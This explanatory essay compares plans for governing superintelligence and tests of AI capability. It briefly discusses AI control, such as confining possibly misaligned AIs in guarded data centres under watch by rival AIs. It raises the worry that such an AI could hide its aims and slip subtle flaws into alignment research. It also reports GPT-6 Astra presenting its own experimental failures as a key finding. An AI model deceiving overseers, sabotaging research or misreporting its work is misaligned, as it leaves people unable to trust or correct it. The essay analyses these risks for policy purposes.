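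Plan A has a different weakness, which is that it needs AIs that can do the work of the best human researchers. ControlAI thinks humans start to lose control when AIs reach that level. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. Because the first AIs this capable might not be aligned, developers would confine them to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and would have AIs from rival companies watch everything they did.

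Those precautions might stop an AI from escaping, but they would not ensure that its research was honest. Kokotajlo himself warns that a smart, misaligned AI could hide its real aims until it no longer had to. Such an AI might offer an alignment method with a flaw too subtle for its human supervisors to notice. The draft treaty raises the related objection that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while systems strong enough to solve it are more dangerous to use. Plan A's best protection is that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but Alexander's own argument implies that the deal would become less stable over time.

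The project estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Kokotajlo gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if it does, but he considers every alternative worse.

### Building controllable superintelligence now

Microsoft proposes to build a version of superintelligence without waiting for a treaty or a new science. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced a team to develop "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that serve people, tend to specialise in one domain and have real limits on their autonomy. Its main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of the difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved at most about 20 percent.

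Most of this is not superintelligence in ControlAI's terms. A system that only diagnoses disease is a powerful tool, and ControlAI would welcome it in Phase 2 if its developer could show that it lacked dangerous capabilities. The AI companion that Suleyman wants for everyone is harder to classify, because it would help people learn, act and work across their whole lives.

Private developers would choose their own limits, so Suleyman names no event that would end the restriction. He concedes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He also says less careful companies might be able to develop AI faster, and that solving this will take coordination between companies and governments. Without it, Microsoft's restraint would protect people only from Microsoft's own systems.

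The best argument for proceeding quickly is that people die while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2026 paper, and Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the abstract. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* puts the death toll behind this comparison at about 170,000 people a day.

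In his simplest model, an average person has about 40 years left to live, but could expect 1,400 if superintelligence ended disease and ageing. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it gives each person (1 − *p*) × 1,400 expected years. This exceeds 40 as long as *p* is below about 97 percent. One critic pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, killing 97 percent of humanity would be justified if it let the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that adding up expected years leaves out something important.

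The 97 percent figure also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The harm from a 20-year halt would be the deaths during those years, about 1.2 billion at the current rate, or 15 percent of everyone alive. Assuming superintelligence would have saved all of these people and safer tools would save none, the halt would be worthwhile by Bostrom's measure only if it raised humanity's chance of survival by a factor of about 1.18, for example from 50 to 59 percent. If the chance was already 90 percent, no halt of that length could be worthwhile, because even certain survival would be too small an improvement.

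This is a serious objection to a long halt for anyone who thinks the risk is around 10 percent. It is much weaker if medical tools could save many of those people, and weaker still if future generations count, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. Suleyman says his restricted systems could deliver "almost all the benefits of AI". If he is right, we would lose very little by banning unrestricted superintelligence.

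Aguirre replies that waiting only delays the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake would lose them for good. That is true for humanity, but someone who dies of cancer in the meantime never gets them, and Aguirre accepts that slower cures are a real drawback. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Plan A also calls for a pause once AI is advanced, but the pause would last years and come after an international agreement.

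### Destinations and evidence

Plan A aims for superintelligence, and the draft treaty assumes someone will eventually build it. Wood and Aguirre leave the choice open. Phase 2 is meant to make superintelligence unnecessary by using tools to give people most of what they want. This difference affects how long the institutions must last. Plan A's inspectors have to succeed until people can trust an AI to take over their work. ControlAI's inspectors would have to prevent superintelligence for as long as anyone might want to build it, with no AI expected to take over from them.

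The plans also differ in the evidence they require before the next step. ControlAI wants a theory that predicts what a system can do before anyone builds it, and Aguirre wants proof before governments raise his cap. The AI Futures Project would build stronger systems under safeguards and study them before raising the ceiling. Relying on theory is safer if scientists can develop it in time. Building stronger systems would allow tests close to the dangerous level, but one of those systems might already be too capable for its safeguards.

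## The points in dispute and the evidence on them

### Theory before the machine

ControlAI wants a theory of intelligence before anyone builds transformative AI, but many inventions came before the theory that explained them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gus Docker gave the steam engine as an example. Engineers tinker until something works, sell it, watch it fail and improve it, and a theory comes later, if at all. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency in 1824.

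Miotti agreed that people can build AI without a theory, since companies are doing so now. But he replied that survivors can learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash, while a technology that endangers everyone allows very few retries. He also called the choice between theory and experiment a false one, because he wants researchers to test today's systems first and develop a theory from the results.

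This is a good reply if the first serious failure of AI is likely to be the last. If weaker systems fail first, in ways that resemble the later failures, AI developers can learn from them as engineers learned from boiler explosions. Nobody knows which is true. Neither man mentioned that Carnot worked out his theory by thinking about engines that already ran. If the regularities of intelligence can be seen only in systems stronger than today's, a halt would slow down the science it is supposed to make time for. For now this is a minor worry, because scientists are far from understanding the systems they have.

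### Testing AI on paid work

A year after Miotti asked for benchmarks that compare AI with remote workers, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published one in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed, such as 3D models, animations and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and its score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

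Some of this increase comes from better equipment. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for an earlier model, Fable 5. The testers gave it up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent, which criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. Testing a model this way is fair, because people will use AI with the best equipment they can get. But better equipment can also raise a model's score after its release without any further training, and a prediction made before training would have to allow for that.

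The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would make testing much cheaper. It calibrated the judge on four older models, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3 percent of the time. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was a malformed lump. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating such software. Because the judge overstated the newer models' acceptance rates by a factor of two to three, it can't be used to determine when a model crosses a capability threshold.

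Even accurate scores are not enough to predict later ones. If eight months separated the results of 2.5 and 15.8 percent, a straight line through them gives about 23 percent for November 2026, and steady exponential growth gives about 45 percent. The actual score was closer to 45 percent. But nobody had a theory that favoured either curve, and the exponential one passes 100 percent, the maximum possible score, early in 2027.

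In coding, the time a task takes a person predicts quite well how difficult it will be for AI. This is not true on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on projects that took professionals longer. AI cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet it finishes in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### One scale or several

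The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then chooses the values for which this formula best fits the published results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. This method's advantage is that it can compare models that took different tests.

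However, the formula contains only the difference between *C* and *D*. If Epoch added 100 to every ability and every difficulty, all the expected scores would stay the same, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Miotti's safety factor can't work on such a scale, because the limit it gives depends on where the zero is. Suppose scientists found that AI can overpower people at an ability of 200, and regulators applied a safety factor of two. The limit would be 100. If Epoch had added 100 to everything, the same finding would put the danger level at 300 and the limit at 150, which is only 50 on the old scale.

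Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out what a true scale of capability would need. Its numbers must reflect a relation that people can observe, such as "at least as capable as". To rank AI systems, scientists must be able to compare any two of them consistently, so that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. To measure how far apart systems are, they also need evidence that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. Compute and energy use also have a true zero, but nobody has found one for capability. Perrier accepts that a single scale may not exist, because one system may be better at some tasks and worse at others.

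Today's leading models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. When Epoch used only mathematics benchmarks, Astra set a record of 170. On software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164.

Epoch also tests AI on its own staff's work. In the October test, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index.

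A third test reverses the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave the models 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch's work test is small, so a few tasks may explain much of the 17-point gap. Still, which of these two models is more intelligent seems to depend on the task.

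A science of intelligence may be possible even if no single number can measure intelligence. Meteorologists predict the weather fairly well using several measures, including temperature, pressure and humidity, and a theory of intelligence might likewise predict a range of abilities. Its supporters could prove their case by publishing, before each training run, the scores they expected on many kinds of work, including tests created after the theory. Their predictions would have to be right for several models in a row and stay right after developers changed their algorithms. If the predictions kept failing even when the supporters had full access to a company's data, 20 years would start to look too short.

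### What software proofs guarantee

Formal verification has advanced much faster than the science of intelligence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points where testers normally feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Such tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. They show that the program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on a mathematical model of a particular type of processor running Linux.

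Such work used to take years of expert labor. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, and wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The comparison makes Claude's work look more impressive than it is, because the seL4 team proved that their system does everything its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. But nobody would have paid experts to prove even the weaker property for 123 libraries.

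Language models are suited to writing proofs even though they make things up. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any invalid ones, so the model has to try again. This is encouraging for ControlAI because people can then safely use proofs from an AI they do not trust.

However, the checker only confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, which may be the wrong theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13 percent) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, even though people in this field define their terms unusually well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof holds only for its own model and specification, and that choosing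 these has become the hard part now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a firm that sells verification, which gives them an interest in this claim, but OpenAI's files support it. A mistake like this in a safety proof could be worse than no proof, since regulators might license a dangerous system because of it.

### From written code to learned networks

A neural network also runs as a program, and Claude might well be able to prove that the program never crashes. That proof would not show whether the network will help someone make a pathogen. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a library to read memory it should not, and that error happens inside the computer, but the harm from a general AI usually happens outside it, after someone has read its answer.

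Written code is also easier to reason about. A programmer writes each part for a purpose, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. Training produces billions of numbers that aren't labeled by purpose. Researchers can prove some things about networks, for example that no tiny change to a given photograph will change a classifier's answer. That is very far from proving that a general model will never help a terrorist. Further training would also change the numbers and require a new proof.

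Fable 5.2 is a good example of the difficulty. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Fable is the version for everyone else, with added safeguards against misuse, but the model still has the dangerous abilities. Phase 0 would require a developer to show that a system lacks such abilities, so Fable would fail. For it to pass, Anthropic would have to remove the abilities, or ControlAI would have to accept a guarantee about the safeguards, and nobody knows how to prove that no request can get past them.

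The Safeguarded AI programme that Miotti cited would avoid part of this problem because it wouldn't try to prove anything about the network itself. People would write a mathematical model of the situation an AI will act in and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI would then propose a plan, with a proof that the plan keeps the risk of those outcomes low enough in the model. A simpler program would check the proof before anyone carried out the plan.

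This approach should work best where engineers already have good models, as they do for electricity grids. Even there, a storm might bring down more power lines than the model allowed for. An AI that talks to people about any subject would need a model of how people react to what they read, and no adequate one exists. Tolmach and Klaus's objection is therefore much more serious for such an AI than for ordinary software, where engineers at least know how the processor works.

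If a power grid controller ran for years without any accident that its proof had ruled out, that would be good evidence that guarantees can hold in the physical world. For general AI, a first step would be to define a single dangerous ability so exactly that hostile experts could not find a way around the definition. No one can prove that an AI lacks the ability until someone has written such a definition.

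### Narrow tools and general models

Miotti's model for transformative AI is AlphaFold, which does one thing very well. But general models produced some of the most impressive mathematics of 2026. In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture more than 160 years old about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Novaknown reports that six checkers accept it.

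In September, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Claude put the argument into a form that a computer can check. By November, Fable 5.2 could do this in 30 hours, though Claude's September proof was public by then and may have helped. Before its release, Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. Claude is a general assistant that people also use to write software and emails.

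These results weaken the case for narrow tools, because they suggest that the world would lose discoveries if it banned powerful general models. Narrow systems might have done the same work with more investment, since AI companies have put most of their money into general ones. Developers could now train a narrow theorem prover on the millions of lines of proof that Claude has written. But Phase 0 forbids using one found system to improve another, and regulators would have to decide whether this training breaks that rule.

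Mathematics is also an unusually easy field in which to use a dangerous AI safely, because people could restrict a general model's output to proofs and check every one. A new drug can't be checked this way, because testing it requires making it and giving it to patients.

### Automating work but not research

Miotti's plan needs AI that can automate most labour without being able to do AI research as well as people can.

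The unevenness of today's AI gives some hope of this. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If such gaps can last, a company might build an AI that is excellent at bookkeeping but useless at AI research.

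But the abilities AI lacks for office work are often the ones it lacks for research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra and one other model shared the top score in October, 65 percent, which the paper calls "still a failed task" because an employer would have rejected or revised everything the models submitted. An AI that noticed mistakes like Astra's could do many office jobs without supervision, and it would also be a much better researcher.

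AI can help with AI research before it reaches that level. In the same month that Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, METR estimated that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's work. There is now evidence, then, for the worry that AI would pass the remote-worker test too late for the test to serve as a warning.

Developers could test whether an AI can do general office work without skills in programming or AI. They could train an assistant without any material on those subjects and see how much ordinary work it could still do. Then they could try to teach it the missing skills. If that took only a few days, anyone who stole the assistant could turn it into a banned system in the same time.

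### An AI that explains and does not act

In their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a possible solution called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain what people have observed about the world, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. When several theories fitted the evidence, the system would take all of them into account, and its probabilities would reflect the uncertainty. It would have no goals and take no actions, so it could be much more general than AlphaFold and still resemble AlphaFold more than an employee.

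Scientist AI would be more useful for science than for labour. It could tell a technician what was probably wrong with a turbine, but it would not order the part. People could also turn it into an agent fairly easily, by repeatedly asking it which step would be most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out that step and reporting the result. A short program could do this, so inspectors would have trouble finding everyone who wrote one. Scientist AI could also answer questions about how to build better AI, and Phase 0 would have to forbid such questions.

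A system with no goals is appealing mainly because it should have no hidden aims. Plan A relies on AI systems to do research, and these might secretly work against the people they advise. A system with no goals would have no reason to do this, provided its training had in fact produced such a system. To show that it had, developers would need to build one about as capable as the best general models, then check that its answers stayed the same when a different answer would have changed what people did with it.
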